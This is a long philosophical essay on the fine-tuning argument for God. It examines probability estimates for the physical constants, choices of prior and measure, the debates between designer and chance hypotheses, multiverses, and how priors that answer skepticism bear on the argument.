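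The figure of 10⁻¹²⁰ comes from comparing the observed cosmological constant with the value physicists expected. *Misapprehensions about the Fine-Tuning Argument* (Hawthorne and Isaacs 2017) says that the other constants of physics all contribute to the cosmological constant, and that their contributions are about 10¹²⁰ times as large as the value we observe. Some are positive and some negative, and they cancel almost perfectly. If you add three numbers picked at random between −1,000 and 1,000, the total will land within 1 of zero less than once in a thousand tries. Similarly, when the contributions are 10¹²⁰ times as large as the observed total, the chance of a total that small is roughly 10⁻¹²⁰.

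Hawthorne and Isaacs imagine that Bill and Melinda Gates spend billions of dollars in a year and that their Microsoft stock gains the same amount, to within a dollar. This would have to happen about ten years in a row to match the fine-tuning of the cosmological constant.

They stress that they don't treat all values as equally likely, and they reject the principle of indifference here even for finite ranges. They base their expectation on physics, which is better than appealing to ignorance, but the calculation still assumes that values near zero weren't specially favored. A physicist who suspected that an undiscovered law keeps the constant near zero would get a much larger probability.

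The figure 10⁻¹²⁰ is the chance of a constant as close to zero as ours, but life could exist with a somewhat larger one. Boyce reports estimates between 10⁻⁶⁰ and 10⁻¹²⁰ for the chance of a life-permitting value.

### Odds of 10¹⁰⁸ to 1

When the likelihood on chance is this small, the odds can favor God even if the figures for God are very low. Suppose the prior for God is one in a million, and the probability that God would choose to make life through laws like ours is also one in a million. Their product is 10⁻¹². The prior for chance is close to 1, so its product with the likelihood is about 10⁻¹²⁰. The odds are then 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁸ to 1 in favor of God.

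Lowering the prior for God to 10⁻¹⁵, about the size of the illustrative figure for recent creation, would still leave odds of 10⁹⁹ to 1 in favor of God. The prior would have to be 10⁻¹¹⁴ to make the odds even. This calculation doesn't settle whether the standards that count against the five-minute world could justify a prior that small.

### How Barnes gets 10⁻¹³⁶

In *A Reasonable Little Question*, the physicist Luke Barnes considers several constants together. He wants to know whether our universe is what we should expect, out of all the ways a universe could have been, if nothing exists beyond nature. Nobody can survey all possible laws, so he keeps the equations of today's standard theories of particles and cosmology and varies only their 31 constants.

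For constants with physical units, such as masses, he takes the range from the theories themselves. A single particle as heavy as the Planck mass would become a black hole, and no current theory covers that case, so he uses the Planck scale as the upper limit. He spreads probability evenly within this range. For constants that are pure numbers, he uses a distribution that peaks at 1, because physicists usually expect such numbers to be neither very large nor very small.

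| Constant | Range or distribution | Values that permit life | Probability by chance, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological constant, as an energy density | Even, from minus to plus the Planck density | Within 10⁻⁹⁰ of the Planck density from zero | 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| Strength of the Higgs field, squared | Even, from zero to the Planck mass squared | Below about 10⁻³³ of the maximum | 10⁻³³ |
| Three numbers that set the masses of the up quark, down quark and electron | Peaked at 1 | Below 3 × 10⁻⁵, 7 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹³ |

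Barnes multiplies the three probabilities and gets 10⁻¹³⁶. His limits are wide, which makes this number larger than stricter limits would. Beyond his limits for the cosmological constant, the universe would either collapse within a second or thin out so fast that no structure could form after the first second. If the Higgs field were stronger than his limit, no atomic nuclei would hold together, so there would be no chemistry.

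He also leaves out constants whose physics is unsettled. Neutrino masses would have contributed another factor of 10⁻³³, but physicists don't know how neutrinos get their mass, and life could exist if they had none.

### Choosing a different measure

Barnes spreads probability evenly over the square of the Higgs field's strength because the other constants contribute to the square. If he had spread it evenly over the strength itself, the probability would have been the square root of 10⁻³³, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. This is the same problem as in van Fraassen's cube factory, with the strength in place of length and its square in place of area. The energy density in the first row is the fourth power of an energy, and spreading probability evenly over that energy increases the probability from 10⁻⁹⁰ to about 3 × 10⁻²³. Together, the two changes raise the combined figure by a factor of 10⁸⁴, from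 10⁻¹³⁶ to 10⁻⁵², which is still tiny.

Jaynes's rule, which gives equal credence to ranges with equal ratios, would change the result much more. Suppose we consider only positive densities of at least 10⁻²⁰⁰ times the Planck density. Values below 10⁻⁹⁰ then cover 110 of the 200 powers of ten and get a probability of 55%. Barnes rejects this kind of distribution because the range includes zero, so the rule needs a lower limit that the theories don't supply. Since physicists also expect contributions of about the Planck size, his choice is easier to defend than Jaynes's.

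It is harder to decide how much to trust the whole framework. Physicists hope to find deeper laws that explain the constants, and those laws might make life-permitting values likely. Barnes answers that deeper laws might equally need more fine-tuning than the present ones, so that the two possibilities cancel out, but they don't cancel when we average probabilities this small. Suppose you give a credence of one in a billion to the hypothesis that most possible ultimate laws would permit life without any tuning. P(life | chance) is then roughly one in a billion, however small a probability the standard theories imply. With the one-in-a-million figures for God, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 against God.

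Barnes has evidence that such laws are rare. Physicists have tried many alternatives to our laws on paper, such as repulsive gravity or electromagnetism without quantum mechanics, and none of them permits life without fine-tuning. This is a good reason for a low credence in life-friendly laws, but hardly a reason for one below 10⁻¹³⁶, as his figure would require.

### Infinite ranges and coarse tuning

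If a constant could take any positive value, no probability distribution can be even over its whole range. Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup argued in 2001 that nobody can therefore call the life-permitting values improbable. Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary constant K, which has the value 12.4 and permits life only between 8.0 and 20.2. If K had to be below a million, an even distribution would give the life-permitting range a probability of 12.2 in a million. If K has no upper limit, its range contains infinitely many stretches of length 1, which, like the infinite list of worlds, can't all be equally probable.

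As the upper limit grows without bound, the probability goes to zero, which seems to make the argument for design as strong as possible. But McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup point out that the probability would also go to zero if K permitted life anywhere between 0.0000000001 and 10,000,000,000, because any finite range is a vanishing share of an infinite one. Nobody would see evidence of a designer in such a coarsely tuned constant.

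Barnes avoids the problem by taking his limits from the theories. He claims only that a constant has no meaning outside the theory that contains it, not that values beyond the Planck scale are impossible. He adds that without finite distributions physicists couldn't test their theories against data. Even if his critics reject his treatment of the pure numbers, the other two rows of the table still give 10⁻¹²³.

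Another response is to allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, notes that some probability theories do this. Each stretch of an infinite range can then have a positive probability, and the narrow range is less probable than the wide one. But the wide range's probability is still infinitesimal, so the coarsely tuned constant would still be overwhelming evidence for design.

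Pruss accepts that consequence. He imagines that a bomb will go off somewhere in an infinite universe, with no place favored over any other. You should be willing to bet at any odds that it won't go off near Earth. If you learned that the blast would be within 10¹⁰⁰ miles, you could do an ordinary calculation and take the bet, and if you learned that it would be farther away, you would be sure to win. Since you would bet either way, you don't need to know which is true. Similarly, widening K's possible range can only make a value between 8.0 and 20.2 less likely, so the argument should still work when the range becomes infinite.

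He seems right that we can reason about such cases without an ordinary probability distribution. But his example requires that no place be favored, and we know of nothing that makes this true of a constant of physics. If we drop this condition, as Hawthorne and Isaacs do, the infinite range and the coarse-tuning problem no longer matter, and the argument depends on the distribution that physics suggests.

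### What a designer would do

A small P(life | chance) isn't enough to support design, because P(life | design) might be just as small. Donahue points out that any three particular poker hands are as improbable as three royal flushes in a row, but we suspect a dealer of cheating only after the royal flushes, because we know what cheats want. Neil Manson argues in *How not to be generous to fine-tuning sceptics* (2018) that we have no such knowledge of God. Defenders of the argument sometimes offer what they call a generous figure of one in a billion for the probability that God would make a life-permitting universe, but it isn't generous to a skeptic who thinks we can't assign any probability at all.

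Barnes and others reply that if not knowing what God would do blocked the fine-tuning argument, we also couldn't learn anything from the stars rearranging themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed, which is absurd. Donahue agrees that this defeats a general appeal to the strangeness of God's mind. But he denies that it shows P(life | design) is more than tiny, so defenders of the argument still need a positive reason to think it is.

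Adding the desire for life to the design hypothesis raises its likelihood to 1 but lowers its prior by the same factor, as happens when a skeptic writes our records into the recent-creation hypothesis. Barnes suggests estimating the probability that God would make life by counting God's possible reasons for creating a universe. If there are *n* equally plausible reasons and one is to make life, the probability is at least 1/*n*, and he doubts that there are 10¹³⁶ such reasons. Donahue answers that there are infinitely many if we count loosely. For example, a designer might want exactly three electrons, or a cosmological constant just outside the life-permitting range.

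His own argument, adapted from Michael Rota, is that life has objective value and three electrons don't, so a designer would have a strong reason to make life and no comparable reason to make most alternatives. Even if you think there is only one chance in a billion that anything has objective value, and one in a billion that a designer would then make life, the product is 10⁻¹⁸, which is far larger than 10⁻¹³⁶.

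This is a good answer to the claim that the probability is unknowable. Someone can be very unsure what a designer would want and still think it far likelier than 10⁻¹³⁶ that the designer would want life. But the conclusion depends on how likely a designer is to make life through laws like ours, which is the probability the second one-in-a-million figure stood for. A designer who wanted life might not do that. Manson points out that if God exists, minds don't need bodies, so a God who wanted minds could have made them without any physics. God could also have chosen laws under which life arises easily.

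Boyce offers an argument for people who think we can't work out God's reasons at all, often because this explains why we can't see the point of suffering. He lets them draw on history instead, including writings that claim to reveal what God intends. They need only judge that, if God exists, some of these claims have a fair chance of being true. Using history this way takes for granted that life exists, so the only new evidence is that the laws make life so hard to get.

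### Indifferent over worlds or over laws

Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2010 that this new evidence doesn't favor design. White replied in 2011 that it does, and Weisberg answered in 2012. Dorst and Dorst's *Splitting the (In)Difference* traces the dispute to two ways of being indifferent about what a designer would do. Both sides agree that the designer in question would be certain to make life, and that without a designer, all worlds containing life are equally probable once we know that there is life.

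Suppose there are three kinds of law, and each allows 1,000 possible settings of the constants and initial conditions. Strict laws permit life at one setting, middling laws at 99, and lenient laws at 900.

| Given that there is life | Strict laws | Middling laws | Lenient laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No designer | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.9 |
| Designer, all life-permitting worlds equally likely (Weisberg) | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.9 |
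| Designer, all kinds of law equally likely (White) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If Weisberg is right, strict laws are as probable with a designer as without one, so discovering that our laws are strict is no evidence for or against design. If White is right, strict laws are about 333 times as probable with a designer. Dorst and Dorst defend White's assumption by comparing the designer to a novelist who wants the hero to overcome a challenge. The novelist controls the whole story, so we have no reason to expect an easy challenge. A designer could likewise choose strict laws for some other purpose and then set the constants to suit them.

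Barnes objects to Weisberg that the order in which we learn things shouldn't matter, and that we should count life and the laws together as evidence. He is right, but this doesn't settle the dispute. In the example, chance produces life under strict laws in one world out of 3,000. White's designer produces it a third of the time, or 1,000 times as often as chance. Weisberg's designer produces it one time in 1,000, only three times as often as chance. The existence of life alone gives the same factor of three, since a third of the 3,000 worlds contain life. Barnes gets his large factor by assuming that a designer is as likely to choose our laws as chance is to produce them, but Weisberg's designer would usually avoid them.

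Dorst and Dorst think we should be unsure who is right and average the two answers. In the example, giving just 1% credence to White's assumption and 99% to Weisberg's raises the probability of strict laws given a designer from 0.001 to about 0.0043.

With realistic numbers, a far smaller credence is enough. They use Robin Collins's estimate that about one in 10⁵³ random settings of our laws would permit life, and imagine the kinds of law spaced evenly along a line, from those that never permit life to those that always do. Laws as strict as ours occupy a narrow band that takes up a fraction ε of the line. On White's assumption, a designer picks from this band with probability ε. On average, half the settings along the line permit life, but only one in 10⁵³ does in the band, so the band contains only 2 × 10⁻⁵³ × ε of all life-permitting worlds. Strict laws therefore support design if your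 credence in White's assumption is above 2 × 10⁻⁵³, which is about the probability of 175 heads in a row, even if every alternative assumption gives such laws no probability.

Passing the threshold shows only that there is some support for design. A 1% credence in White's assumption would multiply the odds on design by at least 5 × 10⁵⁰. Dorst and Dorst say the right credence depends on disputed questions in metaphysics. It should be higher, for example, if the designer intervenes in the world after creating it, or if laws govern events rather than merely summarize them.

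They also point out that Weisberg needs an exact match between the first two rows of the table, while White's conclusion would hold even with large errors in either distribution. But a small mismatch would provide only slight evidence, which might favor chance as easily as design.

The more serious difficulty is that the averaging also applies without a designer. Dorst and Dorst treat it as practically certain that, without one, all life-permitting worlds are equally probable. Suppose you give a one-in-a-million chance to some impersonal principle that would bring about life equally often under every kind of law. Strict laws would then have a probability of at least ε/10⁶ without a designer. If you gave 1% credence to White's assumption and 99% to Weisberg's, the odds on design would rise by a factor of about 10,000, not 5 × 10⁵⁰. That would still be strong evidence, but its strength would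 depend on how plausible you find the impersonal principle and White's assumption, both rather obscure, and no longer on the physics.

### Other universes

On the chance hypothesis, there is only one universe. If there are many universes whose constants vary at random, it is no surprise that some of them permit life, and living things could only find themselves in one of those. White replies that fine-tuning gives us no reason to believe in other universes. If you drop a handful of Scrabble letters and they spell a line from *Hamlet*, you shouldn't conclude that millions of people elsewhere are dropping letters. Their attempts would make it more likely that somebody gets such a line, but not that you do. Philosophers disagree about this objection, partly because you would have seen your letters however they fell, whereas you could only have observed a universe that permits life. White allows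 that if physicists found independent evidence for a multiverse, our universe's constants would no longer need explaining, much as nobody needs to explain why a particular stranger won the lottery. Barnes thinks physicists are far from finding such evidence, since no multiverse theory has well-tested equations, and the theories themselves might need fine-tuning to produce any life.

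## Applying the same priors to the skeptic and to fine-tuning

To learn from experience, we have to favor some possible worlds over others before any evidence comes in. A skeptic who gives all worlds equal credence can't learn, which is a good reason to reject her priors. But the fine-tuning argument seems to rely on equal credence too. Life-permitting values take up a tiny share of the range a constant could have had, but that makes them very improbable only if we spread our credence roughly evenly over the range. If we can reject an even spread when the skeptic proposes it, perhaps we can reject it here too. We can call this the parity argument.

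Some fine-tuning calculations depend directly on the principle of indifference. *Our Life-Friendly Universe* takes 10⁹ as the highest strength of gravity at which observers could exist and 10³⁸ as the highest possible strength, and divides the first by the second to get a probability of 10⁻²⁹. It uses the principle for simplicity and for lack of further information, and acknowledges that the principle is controversial. Anyone who gave up the principle in response to the skeptic has no reason to accept this number.

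The parity argument has a limit, because equal credence in whole worlds makes learning impossible, while equal credence in the values of a constant does not. You could strongly prefer worlds with regular laws, learn from experience as well as anyone, and still spread your credence evenly over the strength of gravity. So you can reject the skeptic's prior and keep an even prior over constants, but you need a reason for it other than neutrality. Hawthorne and Isaacs, who also reject the principle of indifference, find their reason in physics.

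### How strong a preference it would take

A slightly uneven prior won't help the chance hypothesis. Divide the range of a constant into a huge number of equal steps, and let *r* be the share of steps that permit life. Suppose your prior makes each life-permitting step *b* times as probable as each of the others. Then

P(life | chance) = *br* / (*br* + 1 − *r*).

If *b* is 1, the prior is spread evenly and the probability of life is *r*. Let *r* be 10⁻¹²⁰, the figure for the cosmological constant. Making each life-permitting value a trillion times as probable as each of the others raises the probability of life only to 10⁻¹⁰⁸. For that probability to reach 1/2, *b* has to be about 10¹²⁰.

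Anyone who learns from experience already shows nearly that much favoritism, absurd as the amount looks. The table gives the probability that a run of observations will all turn out to be F under each of Carnap's two priors, one giving equal credence to each world and the other giving equal credence to each total.

| Observations, all F | Equal credence in worlds | Equal credence in totals | Ratio |
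|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/11 | 93 |
| 100 | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 1/101 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 400 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹ | 1/401 | 6.4 × 10¹¹⁷ |
| 408 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹²³ | 1/409 | 1.6 × 10¹²⁰ |

After 400 black ravens, the second prior gives what we saw about 6 × 10¹¹⁷ times the probability that an even spread does, and eight more ravens take the factor past 10¹²⁰. These figures are only illustrative, since Carnap didn't design his prior for constants of physics. They also compare two priors, whereas *b* compares two values within one prior, but this makes little difference, because with equal credence in totals, the world with 400 Fs is about 10¹¹⁹ times as probable as any particular world with 200. So the question is whether we have any general reason to favor the values that permit life, since the size of *b* is no objection in itself.

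### What could favor life-permitting values

The preference for unbroken patterns is general. Carnap could state it without knowing what property F was, and it favors a world with no Fs as much as a world where everything is F. A preference for life-permitting values, by contrast, selects those values by their consequences for us. If we allowed ourselves that preference, we could hardly object to a skeptic who has a basic preference for worlds that began five minutes ago.

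The chance hypothesis would do better with a general preference that happens to favor life. One candidate applies to the cosmological constant. Suppose we write the constant as a decimal fraction of the size physicists would expect, and consider only positive values. Spreading our credence evenly over the fractions from 0 to 1 is the same as treating each digit as an independent roll of a ten-sided die. This is the skeptic's prior again, with ten outcomes instead of two. Life requires a fraction below about 10⁻¹²⁰, so the first 120 digits after the decimal point must be zeros. If we instead divide our credence equally among the possible combinations of how many times each digit appears, as Carnap did with Fs, 120 zeros in a row have a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. With the earlier one-in-a-million figures for God, the odds on God fall from 10¹⁰⁸:1 to about 20:1.

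But the observed constant is a sum of enormous terms that nearly cancel. If we start from one of those terms, its first 120 or so digits have to match those of another number, and a preference for repeated digits doesn't make that likely. Choosing whether to apply the preference to the sum or to its parts is like choosing between the length and the volume of van Fraassen's cubes, except that physicists have a reason to start with the parts, since they usually explain large-scale quantities by small-scale ones. Still, two numbers that agree for 120 digits are also a striking pattern, and a physicist who found one would suspect a law behind it.

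The philosopher Cory Juhl argues that the narrow range is itself unsurprising. Life is complex, and any complex thing depends on many independent facts, so a mathematical model of the conditions it needs will contain numbers that have to fall within very narrow limits. Boyce accepts this but distinguishes sensitive constants from stringent ones. A constant is sensitive if only a narrow range of values permits life, and stringent if physics makes it improbable that the constant would fall within that range. A constant can be sensitive without being stringent, because physics might make a value in that range probable. In the formula, a small *r* makes a constant sensitive, but the constant is stringent only if *b* isn't large enough to compensate. Juhl's argument explains why *r* is small but gives no reason to think *b* is large.

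A prior that gave equal credence to all possible worlds might not support the fine-tuning argument. Sinhababu (2016), in *Divine Fine-Tuning vs. Electrons in Love*, points out that the laws connecting minds with matter could have been different. Under some of these laws, a much wider range of physical things would have minds, perhaps even electrons, and under some, intelligent life would be possible whatever the physical constants were. An equal prior has to include these worlds too. A defender of the fine-tuning argument can reply that such laws are bizarre and deserve very little credence. That seems right to me about electrons, but it is the kind of judgment we make about the five-minute world, and anyone who makes it is no longer giving all possible worlds equal credence.

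### Uncertainty about deeper laws

As we saw, even a small credence in deeper laws that favor life can outweigh the standard calculation. We can split that credence into two parts. Let *q* be your credence that a deeper law fixes the constants, and *p* the probability that it would fix them at life-permitting values. Then

P(life | chance) = *qp* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

If *q* is 0.01 and *p* is 0.001, the first term is 10⁻⁵ and the second is too small to matter, so life has a probability of about 10⁻⁵ without a designer. With the one-in-a-million figures for God, the odds are about 10 million to 1 against God. Someone more sympathetic, who gives God a prior of 10% and a 10% chance of making life through laws like ours, would still get odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favor. The argument still has some force, but no longer enough to outweigh everyone's priors.

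The natural reply is that *p* may be tiny. A deeper law that fixes the constants need not fix them at life-permitting values. If all we know about the law is that it picks one value, that value could be anywhere in the range, and *p* is 10⁻¹²⁰ again. In that case it doesn't matter how confident we are that the law exists. It would not be a one-in-10¹²⁰ surprise if a physicist explained the cosmological constant next year, but that shows only that *q* isn't tiny. The law in that explanation would have to yield a life-permitting value, because we already know that the constant has one. To estimate *p*, we have to ask how likely a law would be to yield such a value if we didn't already know that.

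This reply would be decisive if we could be sure of it. Suppose you are 99% confident that *p* is 10⁻¹²⁰ and 1% confident that one possible deeper law in ten would permit life. Your average value for *p* is then 0.001, the figure we started with. To bring the average below 10⁻²⁰, you would have to be almost perfectly certain that deeper laws don't favor life, and a simplicity prior makes that certainty hard to defend. Simple laws tend to produce special values, and a cosmological constant of zero, one of the most special values, would have permitted life.

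But the constant isn't zero, so our evidence rules out the law that made *p* respectable. Whether this restores the fine-tuning argument depends on what a designer would have done, which we again have to guess, as in the dispute between White and Weisberg. A designer who wanted life but otherwise preferred simple values would probably also have chosen zero, so the actual value counts equally against both hypotheses. But a designer who was equally likely to choose any life-permitting value would have been far more likely than chance to produce ours.

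### A designer who wants exactly this world

The standards we applied to the skeptic might also lower the prior for design. In his exchange with Draper on Internet Infidels, Collins agrees that fine-tuning gives us no reason to believe in a generic designer. Defenders of design therefore have to say something about what the designer wants, and fitting those wants to what we observe lowers the prior in the same way as writing our records into a skeptical scenario.

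A penalty for tailoring affects the two cases differently. The copying hypothesis predicts our evidence no better than the ordinary hypothesis does, so it has no advantage in likelihood to offset even a small penalty. The hypothesis of a designer who wants life may have an advantage of up to 10¹²⁰, which is worth about 399 bits of description length. If the designer's aims took 100 more bits to describe than a universe without a designer, design would still be strongly favored. But if P(life | chance) is 10⁻⁵, the advantage is worth only about 17 bits, and a penalty far too small to offset the standard figure of 10¹²⁰ might be enough.

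Swinburne denies any penalty. He thinks theism is far simpler than naturalism and so more probable before we consider any evidence. A God with great but limited power would raise the question of why he had that much power and no more, whereas a God without limits wouldn't. In *The Fine-Tuning Argument*, a 2002 paper on Swinburne's Bayesian version, the philosopher M. C. Bradley objects that this method can't single out traditional theism from a vast number of competitors and that it depends on an objectivist theory of value. Monton (2018), in *Atheistic Induction by Boltzmann Brains*, notes that Richard Dawkins agrees with Swinburne that simplicity is a guide to truth, but considers God very complex. Each ends up with about the credence he started with, because that credence depends mostly on his judgment of simplicity.

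### The debate between Chappell and Adelstein

Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, defended a version of Swinburne's view in his debate with Chappell. *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate* quotes the central passage. Adelstein says that the world contains minds, physical things and abstract objects, and that theism is the hypothesis that one of these, mind, exists without limit. Such a mind has unlimited power and knowledge. Its reason has no defects, so it is motivated to do what is right. Adelstein admits that this is only one of infinitely many possible designers, but he thinks that a limited creator would itself need fine-tuning. Designers with arbitrary powers and desires are, in his view, less probable in the way that laws with an exception in some random patch of space are less probable than uniform ones.

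Chappell answered that we should expect far less suffering if a perfectly good God existed, whereas atheism is at least compatible with what we observe. This objection challenges the simplicity of Adelstein's hypothesis as well as its fit. "An unlimited mind that does what is right" is short. Adding that the mind has good reasons for allowing our world's suffering improves the fit, but it complicates the hypothesis to match the evidence.

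Alexander attacks the claim of simplicity, arguing that removing limits from something adds capabilities and so makes it more complex. Otherwise, he says, a starship should be easier to build than a biplane, because a biplane has more limits. In a footnote he admits that he is treating capability and complexity as the same thing. He defends this for things that people designed or that evolved, and a theist can reply that God is neither. Description length gives the theist some support, since a short program can print the whole Library of Babel but not most of its books. So an unlimited thing may be simple, but we still don't know whether "a mind that knows everything and does what is right" has a short description. Adelstein's account of goodness assumes that there are truths about what is right, which an unlimited mind would follow. If there are, the description of God doesn't have to include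 them. If there aren't, it has to specify what God values, which could take a great many bits.

Alexander expects Adelstein to reply that a mind isn't an assembled object like an airplane. Both Adelstein and Chappell are dualists, who hold that mind doesn't reduce to matter, so they can ask what mind would be like if nothing limited it. Alexander responds by separating consciousness from computation. He is unsure what consciousness is, but he thinks we have a great deal of evidence that brains do the computing. Strokes and drugs change how people think, anesthesia stops them from thinking, and artificial neural networks compute without any exotic ingredient. So even if consciousness isn't physical, it doesn't bring unlimited knowledge and planning with it. This is a good point against anyone who argues from human minds to God. On Draper's view, evidence from nature has no bearing on the intrinsic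 probability of theism, but it can still lower the prior we bring to the fine-tuning argument.

Adelstein is only about 70% confident in theism, less than the fine-tuning calculation would suggest. He thinks a perfectly rational person would be well above 90% confident, but he lowers his own credence to allow for the chance that people reason badly about such questions. The same allowance kept Schwitzgebel's credence in skeptical scenarios near 1%. It is hard to see how anyone who makes this allowance could accept odds of 10¹⁰⁸ to 1 in either direction.

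### God as an answer to skepticism

Descartes argued that God exists and is no deceiver, so we can trust our faculties. Monton asks whether this could work as an argument for God. Theists have a reason to expect induction to be reliable and naturalists don't, so the reliability of induction seems to be evidence for theism. He concedes that it is, but compares theism to the hypothesis that a supernatural sprite who loves heads has just appeared in the room. If the next coin lands heads, that is evidence for the sprite, but it only doubles odds that were tiny to begin with.

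Monton's comparison is fair only if a naturalist's credence that induction will be reliable is something like 1/2. If the naturalist gives all worlds equal credence, that figure is more like the probability of hundreds of heads in a row, and theism gains an enormous advantage. With a prior that favors regular worlds, the naturalist expects induction to work, and theism gains almost nothing. The parity argument is strongest here, because nobody who learns from experience can have the equal credences that would make reliable induction evidence for God.

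David Lewis's modal realism seems to bring back the even spread. Lewis held that every possible world is as real as ours, and that any part of one world can follow any part of another. So for every possible future, there are worlds with exactly our past and that future. Monton argues that in most of the worlds that share our past, everything we care about disappears in the next moment. Alvin Plantinga suggested that there are as many worlds where induction keeps working as worlds where it fails. Monton disagrees, although he grants that nobody has specified a way of measuring sets of worlds that would settle the matter. He prefers to give up modal realism. A theist could instead keep modal realism and add that God exists in every world and deceives nobody in any of them.

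Monton thinks Boltzmann brains give theists a better argument, because here physics itself seems to predict that induction will fail. A theist can say that God wouldn't deceive us and would value lasting moral agents more than momentary brains. An atheist has to adopt the Past Hypothesis, which standard physics makes extremely improbable. Monton illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Huw Price. Described backward, our universe's past is a collapse toward a final crunch, with every particle placed so precisely that matter ends up perfectly evenly spread. Physicists who found a universe collapsing this way would think it the most extraordinary discovery ever made.

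Albert argues that successful predictions justify the Past Hypothesis. If you dig up a boot, for example, you can predict that there may be a matching one nearby. Monton replies that you need memory to know that you made a prediction before you confirmed it, and a Boltzmann brain could have the same memory. His own suggestion for the atheist draws on a measure of complexity by Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette. On this measure, the universe is simple at the beginning, complex in the middle, where we are, and simple again at the end. If simple states are more likely at the boundaries of the universe, an atheist has some reason to accept a low-entropy beginning.

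Monton says this isn't a great argument but is the best he has to offer. Another weakness is that the universe's final state, which has very high entropy, is also simple by this measure. A preference for simple boundaries therefore favors a high-entropy beginning just as much as a low-entropy one, and with a high-entropy beginning you would be a Boltzmann brain. To get the right answer, an atheist needs a prior that favors the simplest account of all the order we observe.

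The theist's answer has a problem too. Monton points out that the argument requires a God who doesn't deceive, not just any God. Gosse denied that a God who made fossils ready-made would be a deceiver. So theists who want to rule out the five-minute world have to claim to know what God would do, and some theists deny that we can know this.

### Doubt about God's reasons

Skeptical theists hold that we understand too little about God's moral reasons to judge, as many people do, that God would not have permitted the Holocaust. Permitting it may have secured some good or prevented some evil that we can't conceive of. Boyce considers how this affects the fine-tuning argument. If we can't say that God would be unlikely to permit the Holocaust, we seem equally unable to say that God would be likely to create life. Perhaps creating life would have sacrificed some greater good, or would have been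 wrong for reasons we can't understand.

The worry also affects the answer to skepticism, since a God with unknown reasons might have a good reason to deceive us. Boyce reports Aaron Segal's reply that believers could have inductive evidence that God's testimony is reliable, or could accept testimony unless they have a reason to doubt it. This may be enough to defend trust in revelation, but it can't help against the five-minute world, because inductive evidence already depends on memory.

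*Fine-Tuning and Confirmation Theory* raises a similar difficulty for everyone who uses the fine-tuning argument. Nobody can avoid assigning a probability to God's creating a fine-tuned universe, and some very natural ways of assigning it make it so low that fine-tuning doesn't support theism. Moderate skeptical theists, who think we have some idea of what God would do, might answer that the probability is at least higher than 10⁻⁶⁰. Boyce isn't sure they can say this without also admitting that God would be unlikely to permit the Holocaust.

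Perry Hendricks offers a different solution. He argues that if God exists, things are good to the extent that they resemble God, and only conscious things resemble God much, so God has a reason to make conscious creatures. Boyce grants that goodness depends on resembling God but says that adding such creatures might still make the world worse overall. Perhaps God's perfection is clearer when God exists alone, or flawed copies of God are grotesque. Boyce doesn't find these ideas plausible, but a skeptical theist can't dismiss them.

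Boyce's own solution, as we saw, relies on history, including alleged revelations, and treats the strictness of the laws as the new evidence. Laws are strict in this sense if physics alone gives life a probability of at most 10⁻⁶⁰. Without God, Bayes' rule gives

P(strict | life) = P(strict) × P(life | strict) / P(life).

Since P(life | strict) is so small, P(strict | life) can be above 10⁻²⁰ only if P(life) is below 10⁻⁴⁰. Boyce argues that P(life) isn't that low, because before anyone discovered fine-tuning, a naturalist could reasonably have suspected that life arises easily under many conditions. Suppose the naturalist gave only a one in 10¹⁰ chance that the laws aren't strict, and a one in 10¹⁰ chance that non-strict laws are relaxed, meaning that they permit life in at least one in 10¹⁰ cases. P(life) is then at least 10⁻³⁰, so P(strict | life) is at most 10⁻³⁰.

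If God exists, the probability of strict laws is at least the probability that God intended to make life, given the historical record, multiplied by the probability that God would then choose strict laws. Boyce thinks neither is tiny. The alleged revelations support the claim that God intended to make life. An omnipotent God could satisfy strict requirements as easily as lax ones, and might prefer strict laws because they are elegant or leave a trace of design.

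One objection is that if we can't estimate the probability that God would make life, we can't estimate it given the historical record either, since we would use Bayes' rule to derive the second from the first. Boyce replies that we can know a product without knowing its factors, just as you know that a circle's circumference divided by its diameter is π without knowing the circle's size. He is right that the probability could be well defined, but a skeptical theist still has to explain why alleged revelations should guide our expectations about God when moral reasoning can't.

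Uncertainty about deeper laws weakens Boyce's argument as much as it weakened the standard one. He builds the low probability of life into his definition of strictness, but physicists can tell us only that the laws look strict under present theories. Suppose that strict-looking laws permit life with a probability of 10⁻⁵, because a deeper law might make life more probable than present theories imply, and that a naturalist's P(life) is 1%. The probability of strict-looking laws, given life, can then be as high as one in 1,000. If each of the theist's two probabilities is 10%, their product is one in 100. Strict-looking laws would then favor God by as little as a factor of ten, compared with 10²⁸ on the earlier figures.
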